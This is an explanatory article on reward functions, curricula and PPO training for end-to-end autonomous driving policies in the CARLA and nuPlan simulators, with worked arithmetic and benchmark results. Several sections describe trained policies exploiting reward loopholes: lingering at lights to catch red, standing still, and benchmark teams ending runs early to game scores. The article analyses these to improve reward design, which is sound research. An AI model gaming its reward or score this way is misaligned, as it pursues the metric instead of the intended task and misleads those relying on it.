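# Reward design and curriculum training for robustness in end-to-end autonomous driving

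## Driving policies, simulators and learning by trial and error

A driving policy is the function that turns what a car observes into steering, throttle and brake commands. In current research, the policy is usually a neural network. One way to train it is reinforcement learning, in which the car drives in a simulator, a reward function scores each moment of the driving, and an algorithm adjusts the network to earn higher scores. The designer has to decide what the reward function rewards and in what order the car encounters new streets, rain and traffic. A deliberate order is called a curriculum. Both decisions affect how well the trained policy copes with conditions it never encountered in training.

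### From sensors to steering

Most self-driving systems have been modular. One component finds lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in the sensor data, another plans a path among them, and a third controls the steering wheel and pedals. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced a widely used open-source simulator, describes a small modular system. A vision network classified each pixel of the camera image as road, pavement, lane marking, moving object or everything else. A planner with five hand-written states (follow the road, turn left, turn right, cross the junction, stop for a hazard) then placed target points ahead of the car, and a conventional controller steered towards them. Much of the appeal of modular systems is that engineers can inspect each part separately, but an error in one part affects the parts that depend on it. In bad weather in an unfamiliar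 town, the vision network often failed to find a drivable path, which left the planner without the input it needed.

An end-to-end policy is a single trained network that maps sensor data to driving commands or a planned path. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to ALVINN, a neural network of the late 1980s, and NVIDIA's later DAVE-2. Newer designs such as UniAD keep recognisable perception and planning stages but train them together on a shared objective, so the distinction between end-to-end and modular systems is no longer sharp.

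Much of the research on rewards and curricula instead concerns planners that run on privileged input, meaning exact positions of vehicles, lanes and lights read from the simulator, which a real car would have to perceive. The main reason is to reduce computation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning often needs billions of steps of experience, and each step requires running the network and later updating it. A planner that reads a compact list of positions can be a small network, but a policy that reads camera images usually has to be larger, and training it for that many steps would take too much computation. Rowe and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning only for a small privileged planner and have a camera-based network learn from it. Privileged input also makes failures easier to diagnose, because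 faulty perception can't be the reason such a planner hits a cyclist.

However, scores obtained with privileged inputs overstate how well the car would drive with real sensors. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), whose planner in *CaRL* uses such inputs, accept that a real perception system could supply them only with lower accuracy. Papers labelled end-to-end may also use privileged inputs. In *An End-to-End Curriculum Learning Approach for Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Anzalone, Barra and colleagues (2022) feed their network three camera images, along with the speed limit and the state of the traffic light taken straight from the simulator.

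### Copying drivers, or trial and error

Imitation is still the dominant way to train an end-to-end policy. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a network learns to predict drivers' actions from recordings of what they observed and did. This requires no reward function and can work well with a modest amount of data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used about 14 hours of driving, four fifths from an automated driver with privileged access and the rest from a human.

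When the network drives by itself, a small steering error can put the car slightly to the left of where any demonstrator drove. The network has few examples from there, so its next error is likely to be larger, and the car drifts further from anything in the recordings. Researchers call this covariate shift. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried to reduce it by nudging the steering at random moments during recording, so that the data included recoveries. Rowe and colleagues argue that more recordings alone will not solve the problem, because training never exposes the network to the consequences of its own actions. Rare events are also hard to learn from recordings. Ordinary driving contains very little emergency braking for pedestrians, for example, so the network has few examples to copy.

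Reinforcement learning addresses the drift directly because the policy trains in the situations that its own mistakes produce. It can also, in principle, outperform any available demonstrator. However, Xu and colleagues point out that it needs millions of interactions, that a policy cannot learn by crashing on public roads, and that safety, comfort, speed and obedience to the law must all be combined into a single reward value. They conclude that imitation is best for giving a policy a reasonable start and reinforcement learning for refining it. Much current practice follows this pattern, though some of the strongest privileged planners learn by trial and error from the beginning.

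### The learning loop

Training proceeds in discrete time steps, often a tenth of a second each. At step *t* the policy receives an observation, such as the car's own speed together with camera images or a list of nearby vehicles. The observation usually leaves out part of the state of the world, since a parked van may hide a child, so some policies take the last few observations as input. The policy then produces an action, typically a steering value and a value for throttle or brake. The simulator advances one step, the reward function returns a number *r*ₜ, and the policy receives a new observation. An episode ends when the car reaches its goal, runs out of time or, in many set-ups, hits something.

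The algorithm does not try to maximise the reward of the moment. Its target is the return, the sum of rewards over the episode with later rewards discounted:

*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Small differences in the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, matter a great deal. At ten steps a second, a collision five seconds away is fifty steps ahead. Its penalty now counts for about 60% of its full value if γ = 0.99, but only about 0.5% if γ = 0.9, so a policy trained with the lower value has almost no reason to start braking.

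After a stretch of driving, the algorithm updates the network's parameters so that actions followed by good returns become more likely. The driving work discussed here usually does this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO lets the current policy drive, often in many copies of the simulator at once, and collects a batch of experience. An auxiliary estimate, the value function, predicts the return to expect from each situation. An action's advantage measures how much better the outcome was than this prediction, and is negative if the outcome was worse. PPO then makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowering that of the others. Reusing data reduces the amount of driving needed, but a few lucky or unlucky episodes can move the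 policy far from anything that worked. PPO limits this risk by clipping the incentive to change the policy. Once the new policy's probability for an action has moved by more than a set fraction from the old one, commonly 20%, moving it further in the favoured direction brings no gain. The algorithm then discards the batch and collects a new one. Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run 1. The average score was 0.82 with the 20% limit and −0.39 with no limit.

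PPO is a model-free method, meaning it learns from experience without first learning to predict how the world will respond. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that used CARLA, more than 80% of which relied on model-free methods.

### The CARLA simulator

CARLA is a three-dimensional driving simulator built on a commercial game engine. Its first release had two towns, one with 2.9 km of road for training and one with 1.4 km for testing. It now has many more towns. Anzalone and colleagues could test in eight, and the current benchmark also includes freeways and rural roads. Researchers set the weather by choosing a preset, such as "WetCloudySunset", which determines the cloud, rain, puddles and sun position. The 2017 version combined nine kinds of weather with two kinds of light.

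The researcher also chooses how many other vehicles and pedestrians to add. A simple built-in controller drives the vehicles. It keeps them in lane, obeys lights and speed limits, and tries to avoid collisions. Pedestrians prefer pavements and marked crossings but may cross anywhere. One common test protocol has three levels of traffic: none, regular (50 vehicles and 50 pedestrians) and dense (100 vehicles and 200 pedestrians). A scenario consists of a road layout, a start, a goal and a set of other road users. Researchers assemble training and tests from these scenarios.

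CARLA supplies a route as a series of waypoints, each a position with an instruction such as "turn left at the intersection" or "move one lane to the right". In the public benchmark, the CARLA Leaderboard, consecutive waypoints can be hundreds of metres apart, so they give only the kind of directions a satnav would. Many training set-ups use a denser string of waypoints along the middle of the lane, which lets a reward function measure how far the car has strayed from them. The benchmark allows cameras, lidar, radar and positioning sensors, and in one track a detailed map, but it bans privileged information. Researchers therefore report results for privileged planners on other CARLA routes, which they run on their own machines.

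### Scoring a drive

Two numbers dominate reported results. Route completion is the percentage of the planned route that the car has driven. The driving score is route completion multiplied by an infraction penalty, a factor that starts at 1 and falls with each offence. How fast it falls depends on the version of the benchmark. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current rules, add the offences up:

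penalty factor = 1 / (1 + sum of coefficient × number of infractions)

Under the older rules, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each offence multiplied the factor by a fixed amount.

| Infraction | Version 2.1 (coefficient added) | Version 2.0 (factor multiplied) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.60 | 0.65 |
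| Running a red light | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Suppose a car completes 80% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light. Under version 2.1, the penalty factor is 1 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40), or about 0.476, and the driving score is 80 × 0.476 ≈ 38.1. Under version 2.0, the factor is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 and the score is 33.6. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, because the same driving scores differently under each. Jaeger and colleagues report scores on the 2.0 scale.

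When version 2.1 was released in March 2025, CARLA explained that the organisers had changed the scoring formula because teams were deliberately ending runs early, since driving further risked losing more points than it could gain. For example, if a driver hits another vehicle after every tenth of the route, its score under version 2.0 peaks at 7.2 after two tenths and falls to 0.6 by the end. Under version 2.1, the same driver has 8.3 after two tenths and 12.5 at the end, so it scores higher by finishing the route.

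### The order of training

The simplest way to choose training scenarios is to draw them at random, with equal probability throughout training. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) starts from large-scale training in which this uniform sampling is the default. A curriculum instead puts the scenarios in a planned or computed order, usually from easy to hard. The reasoning is that an untrained policy placed in dense traffic crashes within seconds, which ends the episode before the policy has learned much about steering, let alone junctions. Anzalone and colleagues, for example, set five stages by hand, from a few fixed starting points on empty roads to crowded streets in varied weather. An algorithm can also choose the order based on the policy's results.

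### Robustness and safety

Advocates of curricula often promise robustness, which is easily confused with safety. Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions differ from those of training. Safety is how often and how severely the car causes harm, measured against a stated standard. A car that crashes once every kilometre in each of eight towns is consistent but unsafe. Another car might crash once every 1,000 km in its training town and once every 100 km elsewhere. Its crash rate rises tenfold outside the training town but is still a hundredth of the first car's.

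In the 2017 CARLA results, the reinforcement-learning policy lost less of its performance in a new town than the modular system did, but it hit vehicles more often in both towns. The modular system averaged 16.4 km between collisions with other vehicles in the training town and 0.51 km in the new one, keeping about 3% of its distance. The reinforcement-learning policy went from 0.58 km to 0.41 km, keeping about 70%. In the new town, it also drove further between collisions with pedestrians than the modular system did. Anzalone and colleagues report a similar result. Their policy, trained in a single town, behaved consistently in all eight, but it drove at only about 9 km/h and collided often.

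The driving score is not enough to judge safety either. Under version 2.1, a car that finishes its route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, about the same as a car that drives half the route faultlessly and then stops for good, leaving aside any penalty for slowness. Any claim about harm needs separate counts of collisions, and preferably their severity.

### From ten million steps to a trillion

Reinforcement learning performed poorly in early tests in CARLA. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their policy from camera images for 10 million steps, about 12 days of continuous driving, with an older algorithm called A3C. In the training town, with traffic, it reached its goal in 7% of episodes, against 77% for the modular system and 83% for imitation. In the new town the figures were 2%, 24% and 38%. The algorithm itself seems to have been sound, since a copy had learned to navigate a maze in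 the same number of steps. The researchers' explanations included the greater difficulty of city driving and a simulator too slow for the usual long search for good settings. They also noted that hundreds of millions of training steps were common in the field.

For some years, the number of samples used to train driving policies barely grew. Kendall and colleagues taught a real car in about half an hour to follow a lane on an empty 250-metre stretch of road. In CARLA's simulated traffic, according to Jaeger and colleagues, researchers who used PPO typically stopped at between 1 and 10 million samples. In 2025, Jaeger's team trained its own planner on 300 million samples in CARLA and 500 million in nuPlan, a lighter simulator based on recorded real traffic.

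Training on more samples required a different type of simulator. CARLA is slow because it renders its streets in detail. Gigaflow and PufferDrive represent the world as objects such as vehicles and lanes, so a single machine can simulate large amounts of traffic. Gigaflow's training took about a trillion samples, and its developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites this figure as motivation for trying to build a similar system for real streets in Tartu, Estonia. Jaeger and colleagues came close to Gigaflow's score on one nuPlan test (93.1 against 93.8) with a thousandth of the samples, but the sample counts are not directly comparable, because Gigaflow counts the experience of every vehicle in the scene and CaRL counts that of only one car.

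Simulators that produce camera-like input are now catching up in speed. Rowe and colleagues' simulator runs about 50,000 steps a second with rendered images on one graphics processor. At that rate, the whole 2017 training budget would take a little over three minutes. Its streets are made of plain boxes and flat strips, so a policy trained there still has to learn to interpret real photographs.

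## Writing the reward: progress, collisions, route errors and speeding

How a reward combines progress, collisions, route errors and speeding affects which driving style scores highest and how easily the algorithm can learn it. Anzalone and colleagues chose an unusually short formula whose value a reader can calculate by hand.

### A reward with three cases

At every step, exactly one of three cases applies:

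- If the car collides, the reward is a fixed penalty, −*c*.
- If the car exceeds the speed limit, the reward is the limit minus the speed.
- Otherwise, the reward is speed × similarity / (*d*/2)².

Here *d* is the distance to the next waypoint. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the waypoint, so it is 1 when the car points straight at the waypoint, 0 when it points at right angles to it and −1 when it points directly away. Anzalone and colleagues wanted to avoid weighting many separate terms against each other, and the collision penalty is the only explicit weight in the formula.

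Dividing by the squared distance still weights the reward heavily towards being close to a waypoint. For illustration, with numbers that are not from the paper, a car that points straight at a waypoint 4 m away and drives at speed 20 earns 20/2² = 5. A car at speed 2, half a metre from its waypoint, earns 2/0.25² = 32, more than six times as much at a tenth of the speed. At 10 cm, the slower car would earn 800.

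Driving faster does not make up for this. A car at twice the speed earns twice as much per step but spends half as many steps on each stretch of road, so its total reward for the stretch is about the same. Only the discount factor and the fixed episode length favour driving faster. A slow car may even do better, because the simulator measures the distance only once per step. At ten steps a second, a car moving at 20 m/s covers 2 m between measurements and will often skip the high-reward last half metre, while a car at 2 m/s gets two or three measurements inside it.

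Anzalone and colleagues attribute their policy's low speed of about 9 km/h to poor coordination of throttle and brake, and suggest too little exploration or an unsuitable network as possible causes. The reward may well have contributed too, but no experiment distinguishes between these explanations. The paper gives neither a minimum for *d* nor a value for the collision penalty, though the code that Anzalone, Barra and Nappi link to in their slides may set both. These values matter because if the penalty were 100, for instance, the slow car in the example would recover the lost reward in four steps.

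Route errors reduce the reward only through the similarity term. A car heading directly away from its waypoint at speed 20 gets −5 when it is 4 m away, but only −0.05 when it is 40 m away. The penalty therefore shrinks as the car gets farther from its waypoint, which is the opposite of what a designer would want. The route penalty also disappears when the car speeds, because the second case then replaces the third. With a limit of 30, a car at speed 31 gets −1 whichever way it is pointing, whereas a car driving at exactly 30 away from a waypoint 4 m behind it gets −7.5. The formula has no term for red lights, although the network receives the state of the traffic light as an input.

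### Splitting the value estimate

Rewards that vary this much cause problems for PPO's value function. Anzalone and colleagues allowed for returns between minus one million and one million, and observed advantages of around 100,000. Their episodes lasted 512 steps, so a return of a million would require an average of about 2,000 points per step. Several metres from a waypoint, the formula gives single-digit rewards. Unless the collision penalty was enormous, returns of that size must have come from steps very close to a waypoint.

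A value function normally learns by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and the actual return. When returns are huge, so are the errors, and a single update can change the network drastically. The usual remedy is to rescale returns to an average of zero and a standard variance. Anzalone and colleagues object that the right scale keeps shifting as the policy improves, so they had the network predict two smaller numbers instead, a base *b* between −1 and 1 and an exponent *e* between 0 and 6:

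value = *b* × 10^*e*

They split the actual return in the same way and train on the error

(difference in bases)² / 4 + (difference in exponents)² / 36

Each squared difference is divided by its largest possible value, so both parts count equally and the error at any step cannot exceed 2. Suppose the true return is 50,000 (0.5 × 10⁵) and the network predicts 5,000 (0.5 × 10⁴). The ordinary squared error is about two billion, while the split error is 1/36, or about 0.03.

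Predicting an exponent makes the network's estimates less precise. If it predicts 5.1 when the correct exponent is 5, its estimate becomes about 63,000 instead of 50,000, yet the error is only 0.0003. A collision penalty of a few hundred points would be hard to detect in an estimate that coarse.

The advantages needed rescaling too. A common method subtracts the batch average, which can turn a small positive advantage negative, so that PPO discourages an action that went better than expected. Anzalone and colleagues instead divide positive advantages by the largest positive one, and negative advantages by the size of the most negative one. This keeps every sign, but one extreme value shrinks all others of the same sign. If the largest advantage is 100,000, for example, an advantage of 100 becomes 0.001. Both techniques make training more stable without changing what the reward favours. Treating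 any distance below 1 m as 1 m would be simpler, and would cap the reward at four times the speed.

### Adding up weighted terms

Most designers add separate terms, each with its own weight. For the 2017 CARLA experiments, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used five:

*r* = 1000 × progress towards the goal (km) + 0.05 × gain in speed (km/h) − 0.00002 × new collision damage − 2 × increase in overlap with the pavement − 2 × increase in overlap with the opposite lane

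Overlap is the fraction of the car's footprint that lies on the pavement or in the wrong lane. Every term measures a change since the previous step, so the car loses points for moving onto the pavement but not for staying there. It gains 1 point per metre of progress, loses 2 points when it drives fully onto the pavement, and gets those 2 points back when it returns to the road. A car that drives 100 m along the pavement therefore gains 100 points and loses 2. The test instead counted a new infraction for every two seconds that the car stayed on the pavement.

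The trained policy did often drive on the pavement. In the training town, with traffic, it averaged 0.75 km between pavement infractions and 0.18 km between incursions into the opposite lane, compared with 18.3 km and 10.2 km for the modular system. The policy was weak in most respects, so the reward cannot be the only cause. Dosovitskiy and colleagues think its better record with pedestrians may be due to the large negative reward for hitting one.

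Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020), in *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, charge for bad driving at every step that it lasts:

*r* = *v* − 200 × collision − 10 × speeding − out of lane − 5α² − 0.2|α|*v*² − 0.1

The forward speed *v* is in metres per second and the steering angle α in radians. "Collision", "speeding" and "out of lane" equal 1 when they apply and 0 otherwise. The two steering terms discourage sharp turns, especially at high speed, and the final 0.1 discourages standing still.

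On a straight road at the intended maximum of 8 m/s (29 km/h), the car earns 7.9 points a step. Outside its lane it still earns 6.9, so it has little incentive to stay in its lane. A collision cancels the reward from about 25 steps, or two and a half seconds, of good driving. At 9 m/s the reward drops to −1.1, but the speeding penalty is flat while the reward for speed keeps rising, so above 18 m/s (65 km/h) the car earns more than it does at the intended maximum. A car in a town with 100 other vehicles may never get the chance to exploit this, but nothing in the formula prevents it. The speeding penalty of Anzalone and colleagues grows with the excess speed and doesn't have this problem.

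Performance depends on the algorithm and the inputs as well as the reward, so a fair test of a reward has to hold the other two fixed. Chen and colleagues trained four standard algorithms on the same reward and found that they hardly worked. Their own method, which compresses camera and lidar images into a compact description of the scene, did far better.

Most rewards in the literature are additive in this way. In the survey by Delavari and colleagues, the most common terms include penalties for collisions, terms for speed and penalties for straying from the lane centre. They list about 70 papers with a collision term but only seven with a term for breaking traffic rules, such as running a red light. Many published policies were therefore trained without a direct incentive to obey traffic lights.

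### Penalising an infraction or ending the episode

A designer who wants fewer collisions can subtract points for each one or end the episode when one happens. Many do both. Delavari and colleagues list nearly 60 papers in which a collision ends the episode, and eight in which a traffic offence ends it.

Ending the episode removes all the reward the car would have earned afterwards. Under Chen and colleagues' reward, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, steady driving at 7.9 points a step has a long-run value of 7.9/(1 − 0.99) = 790, so losing it is a much stronger deterrent than the 200-point penalty. A poor policy earning only 1 point a step would lose about 100. The deterrent therefore grows as the policy improves, and exploration puts less reward at risk early in training.

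A large fixed collision penalty affects an untrained policy most. Under the same reward, standing still for a whole 500-step episode loses 50 points before discounting. An untrained policy that moves off and soon crashes loses well over 100, so it is likely to learn first to stand still. One possible response is to change the penalty during training, and *CuRLA* (2025) introduces a collision penalty as part of its curriculum.

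Ending the episode at a collision also has drawbacks. If every further step would lose points, the policy can score highest by crashing at once. The policy also isn't trained on what to do after a minor collision. Dosovitskiy and colleagues ended training episodes at a collision but let test episodes continue, so their policy had no training for what followed its first collision in a test. And if ending the episode is the only penalty, hitting a pedestrian is penalized the same as hitting a lamp post.

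A third method multiplies the reward for progress by a factor between 0 and 1 for each rule that the car is breaking. Driving badly then earns less reward than driving well, but never less than standing still, so training does not push the policy to stop driving altogether. The weakness is that the factors have no effect on a car that is making no progress, because its reward for progress is already zero.

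### Rewarding the car for following a planner

For several years, the leading reinforcement-learning planners in CARLA used a more elaborate additive reward. Toromanoff and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and Zhang and colleagues adopted it in 2021 for Roach, a privileged planner that they also used to teach camera-based policies. Hand-written rules compute a desired speed, position and heading for the car, and the reward at each step depends on how closely the car matches them. Researchers call such a reward dense because it gives the policy informative feedback at every step, so learning doesn't require tracing a crash or a completed route back to the actions that led to it.

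Jaeger and colleagues object that the policy can then become only about as good as the rules, since the reward treats the rules' choices as correct. They also found a loophole in the Roach reward. About two million samples into training, a policy trained with it would stop at traffic lights and stay there when they turned green.

The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step. The speed term that Jaeger and colleagues used to reproduce Think2Drive, another planner with a reward of this type, makes the arithmetic easy to follow:

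speed reward = 1 − |speed − desired speed| / 7.5

A stationary car earns a reward of 1 per step at a red light. At a green light on a clear road with a 30 km/h limit, it earns 0.11, because the desired speed is 80% of the limit, about 6.7 m/s. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. If a light were red for 40 seconds and green for 10, a car that never moved would average about 0.82 per step. A skilled driver could earn 1 by driving on at green, but an unskilled one would risk a crash, which waiting avoids.

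In many training runs, the policy eventually abandoned this behaviour, but traces remained. In one example, a fully trained policy approached a green light at 4 m/s, slowed to 3 m/s, and accelerated to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that the policy was trying to catch the next red light.

The rule for route errors caused a different problem. A route-planning algorithm chose a lane for every part of the journey, and the episode ended if the car strayed more than 3.5 m from it. On roads with several lanes, this in effect counted sensible lane changes as route errors. The policy could not choose a lane to suit the traffic and had to change lanes where the algorithm had chosen, sometimes into the path of another vehicle.

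### Route completion as the only source of reward

CaRL, the planner that Jaeger and colleagues developed in response, combines multiplication with ending the episode:

*r* = *RC* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × …) − *T*

*RC* is the percentage of the route the car completed during the step. Each *p* is a soft penalty factor that equals 1 unless the car is breaking the corresponding rule. *T* is a small terminal penalty that applies only when a major infraction ends the episode.

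| Event in CARLA | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Collision with any object | Episode ends, *T* = 1 |
| Running a red light | Episode ends, *T* = 1 |
| Leaving the road, or passing a stop sign without stopping | Episode ends, *T* = 0 |
| Straying more than 30 m from the route | Episode ends, *T* = 0 |
| Failing to exceed 0.1 m/s for more than 90 seconds | Episode ends, *T* = 0 |
| Driving on the pavement or in an opposing lane | Factor of 0 |
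| Straying from the lane centre, except at junctions | Factor falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | Factor falls from 1 to 0 as the excess reaches 8 km/h |
| Course that would lead to a collision within a second | Factor of 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Breaking *n* of six limits on acceleration, jerk and rotation | Factor of 1 − *n*/12 for the next 500 steps |

On a 1 km route, a car driving at 10 m/s completes 0.1% of the route in a tenth of a second and earns 0.1. If it is 4 km/h over the limit, it earns 0.05. If it is also halfway between the lane centre and the marking, it earns 0.025. Multiplying progress by a penalty has no effect when the car makes no progress, as when it has braked violently to a standstill. Because the last two penalties stay in force for 500 steps, about 50 seconds, such a car still earns less for some time after it moves off again.

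Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward around three principles. First, the total should be finite. Since a route has only 100 percentage points, a car cannot accumulate reward by waiting. Second, the reward should specify what to achieve but not how to achieve it. Third, driving that maximizes the reward should also maximize the benchmark's driving score, which is true here because both reach their maximum when the car completes the route without an infraction. The third principle covers only perfect driving, so checking whether a reward ranks two imperfect drives in the right order requires separate tests.

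The second principle holds only partly. No rule-based planner computes a desired speed or position, but the penalty for leaving the lane centre does prescribe how to drive. Jaeger and colleagues included it because the policy ignored lanes without it. The designers also had to choose numbers by hand, such as the 8 km/h and the 500 steps.

The discount factor also changes the incentives. At 0.99 per step, a reward 40 seconds away is discounted to less than 2% of its value, so PPO mostly maximises progress over the next several seconds. This gives CaRL a reason to drive fast, because without discounting a slow trip would earn the same reward as a fast one. Discounting also discourages long waits. Suppose the car is on a 1 km route, 3 m short of the point where it would run a red light, and the light will stay red for 40 seconds. Driving on earns 0.3 before the episode ends, while waiting and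 then driving at 10 m/s has a discounted value of at most about 0.18. Running the light would therefore be the better choice if there were no terminal penalty. Even a small penalty of *T* = 1 reduces its value to −0.7, which makes waiting better. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that a policy early in training would not lose points merely for starting to drive.

CaRL's reward gives the same penalty for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting a post, at any speed, so it does not reflect how serious a collision is. The CARLA driving score deducts more for hitting a pedestrian.

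### The mini-batch experiment

Earlier researchers had found that simple rewards worked on empty roads but not in traffic. Jaeger and colleagues found the same at first, but the result reversed when they changed the mini-batch size, the number of samples that PPO averages over in each update. They trained the same type of planner with each reward and tested it on longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes, each 1 to 2 km long with 5 to 21 hazardous situations. Each driving score below is the average of five training runs, and the ± figure is their standard deviation.

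| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batch, the policy trained on the Roach reward stood still on many routes. A car stopped in the right place and facing the right way satisfied the position and heading terms and lost reward only on the speed term. Standing still was a local optimum, where any small change in behaviour lowers the reward even though a very different behaviour would earn more. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that the noisier updates from smaller mini-batches had previously helped the policy escape.

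The number of updates may also have affected the result. Collecting four times as much driving before each round of updates enlarged the mini-batches, but it meant that the same total amount of driving allowed only a quarter as many updates. By the end of training, the policy with the Roach reward had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer, so longer training might have helped. The policy with CaRL's reward had the same reduction in updates and still improved by 17 points, so the difference between the rewards remains, but it is less certain that the Roach policy was permanently stuck.

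With each reward at its best setting, CaRL's simple reward scored 38 and Roach's scored 34, a difference well within the variation between runs. The main advantage of CaRL's reward is that it tolerates large mini-batches, which allow many simulators to collect data in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues used this to increase training from 10 million samples with a mini-batch of 1,024 to 300 million with a mini-batch of 16,384. The driving score rose from 31 to 64, and route completion from 63% to 82%. Training took a week on one server with eight GPUs.

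The starting score was 31 instead of 38 because the policy's input had changed in the meantime. Its view now extended 78 m ahead instead of 30 m, and the lane-by-lane route was visible only at junctions. Before this change, the policy had kept following the route line drawn in its input even when the reward allowed it to use other lanes. Removing most of the line let it choose its own lane, and together with the longer view this reduced the rate of vehicle collisions from 1.41 to 0.91. But the policy now took wrong turns, so route completion fell from 94% to 63% and the driving score fell by 10 points. The extra training recovered much of the loss.

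### How CaRL compares with other planners

All the planners in the next table use privileged input. The last two columns give the benchmark's collision rates, for which lower is better.

| Planner | Method | Driving score | Route completion | Pedestrian collisions | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% | 0.01 | 0.36 |
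| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% | 0.45 | 2.42 |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% | 0.97 | 2.55 |

CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach reflects more than the reward. Roach scored 22 with its original training settings, and Jaeger and colleagues had already raised that to 33 by using PPO settings developed for Atari games. CaRL also had 30 times as many samples and a wider view. Think2Drive's developers have not released their code and their paper omits several settings, so it had to be reimplemented, which may partly explain its score of 7.

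The rule-based planner, PDM-Lite, outscored the learned policy, CaRL, by 9 points. PDM-Lite reads from the simulator which hazardous situation is about to occur, information no real car could have, and applies rules written for that situation. Jaeger and colleagues argue that nobody could write such rules for the full variety of real traffic. That is plausible, but on this benchmark PDM-Lite had half as many vehicle collisions as CaRL. Its lower speed may explain some of that difference, since it averaged 12.5 km/h against CaRL's 16.4. It also incurred 4.5 times as many penalties for driving too slowly.

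CaRL's main failures were missing motorway exits and being hit from behind by cars that had run a red light, which CARLA counts as CaRL's fault. The reward is lenient on route errors such as missed exits. A wrong turn ends the episode only once the car is 30 m off its route, and there is no terminal penalty.

Jaeger and colleagues had to change the reward for nuPlan, where every simulation lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. A car that has finished has no more reward to lose, so their policies drove aggressively to make quick progress and took less care to avoid collisions. They added a survival bonus for every step without a terminal infraction, which accounts for 60 of the 100 available points and so outweighs route completion.

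The nuPlan score also runs from 0 to 100. It combines progress, time to collision, speeding and comfort, and falls to zero after a serious failure such as a collision. CaRL scored 91.3 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to it. Diffusion Planner, the best imitation-based planner without added rules in the comparison, scored 89.6 and 82.7. The rule-based PDM-Closed was again slightly ahead of CaRL, at 92.8 and 92.1.

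These results cover a limited range of driving. Jaeger and colleagues considered speeds of up to 80 km/h and seven types of hazardous situation, trained and tested the policy in the same towns, and did not try it on a real car. The comfort limits in CARLA were also very loose, allowing braking at up to 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. In nuPlan, where the limits come from human driving, the maximum was about 4 m/s².

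### When a dense reward is the better choice

The best evidence for dense rewards also comes from the mini-batch experiment. At a mini-batch size of 256, the Roach reward beat CaRL's by 13 points because its guidance at every step made up for the limited experience. A team that can run only a few simulators may do better with a dense reward, provided it watches for loopholes like the one at the traffic lights.

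The choice of algorithm may also matter. PPO learns from rewards added up over long stretches of driving, so it can still learn when informative feedback is rare. Methods such as soft actor-critic, which Chen and colleagues used, learn mainly by comparing predictions from one step to the next. Jaeger and colleagues tested their reward only with PPO, but warn that methods like soft actor-critic may struggle with it.

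They also obtained their highest nuPlan scores with an additive reward. They added up progress, speeding, comfort and time to collision with the weights that the nuPlan score uses, instead of multiplying progress by the other three. They also doubled the training to a billion samples. The score rose to 93.9 with replayed traffic and 93.1 with reactive traffic, ahead of PDM-Closed in both. Since they changed the reward and the amount of training together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

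In preliminary experiments, the same additive reward made driving in CARLA worse. A stationary car scores perfectly on speeding, comfort and time to collision, so the policy tended to learn not to drive. This was less of a problem in nuPlan, because the car starts each scene at the recorded human driver's speed, so it has to drive at first, and a replayed vehicle may hit it if it stops. An additive reward that works in one simulator may therefore fail in another just because cars start from rest there.

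Gigaflow varied the reward weights at random during training and gave the policy the current values as an input, so that one network learned many driving styles. Getting a good driver then required tuning these weights after training. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that learning so many styles is one reason Gigaflow needed so many samples.

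## Checking a reward function for flaws

Jaeger and colleagues found the green-light loophole by watching a policy that had already learned to exploit it. A designer can catch many flaws before training by imagining a few drives, adding up the reward for each and seeing whether better drives score higher. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks, the most revealing of which work this way. They applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, studied ten of them closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details.

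| Check | What to look for | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for habits instead of outcomes, with no guarantee that it is harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Preference order | Two drives that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other | 7 of 9 reward functions gave a crash halfway a higher return than staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and parking earn the same | None of the 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
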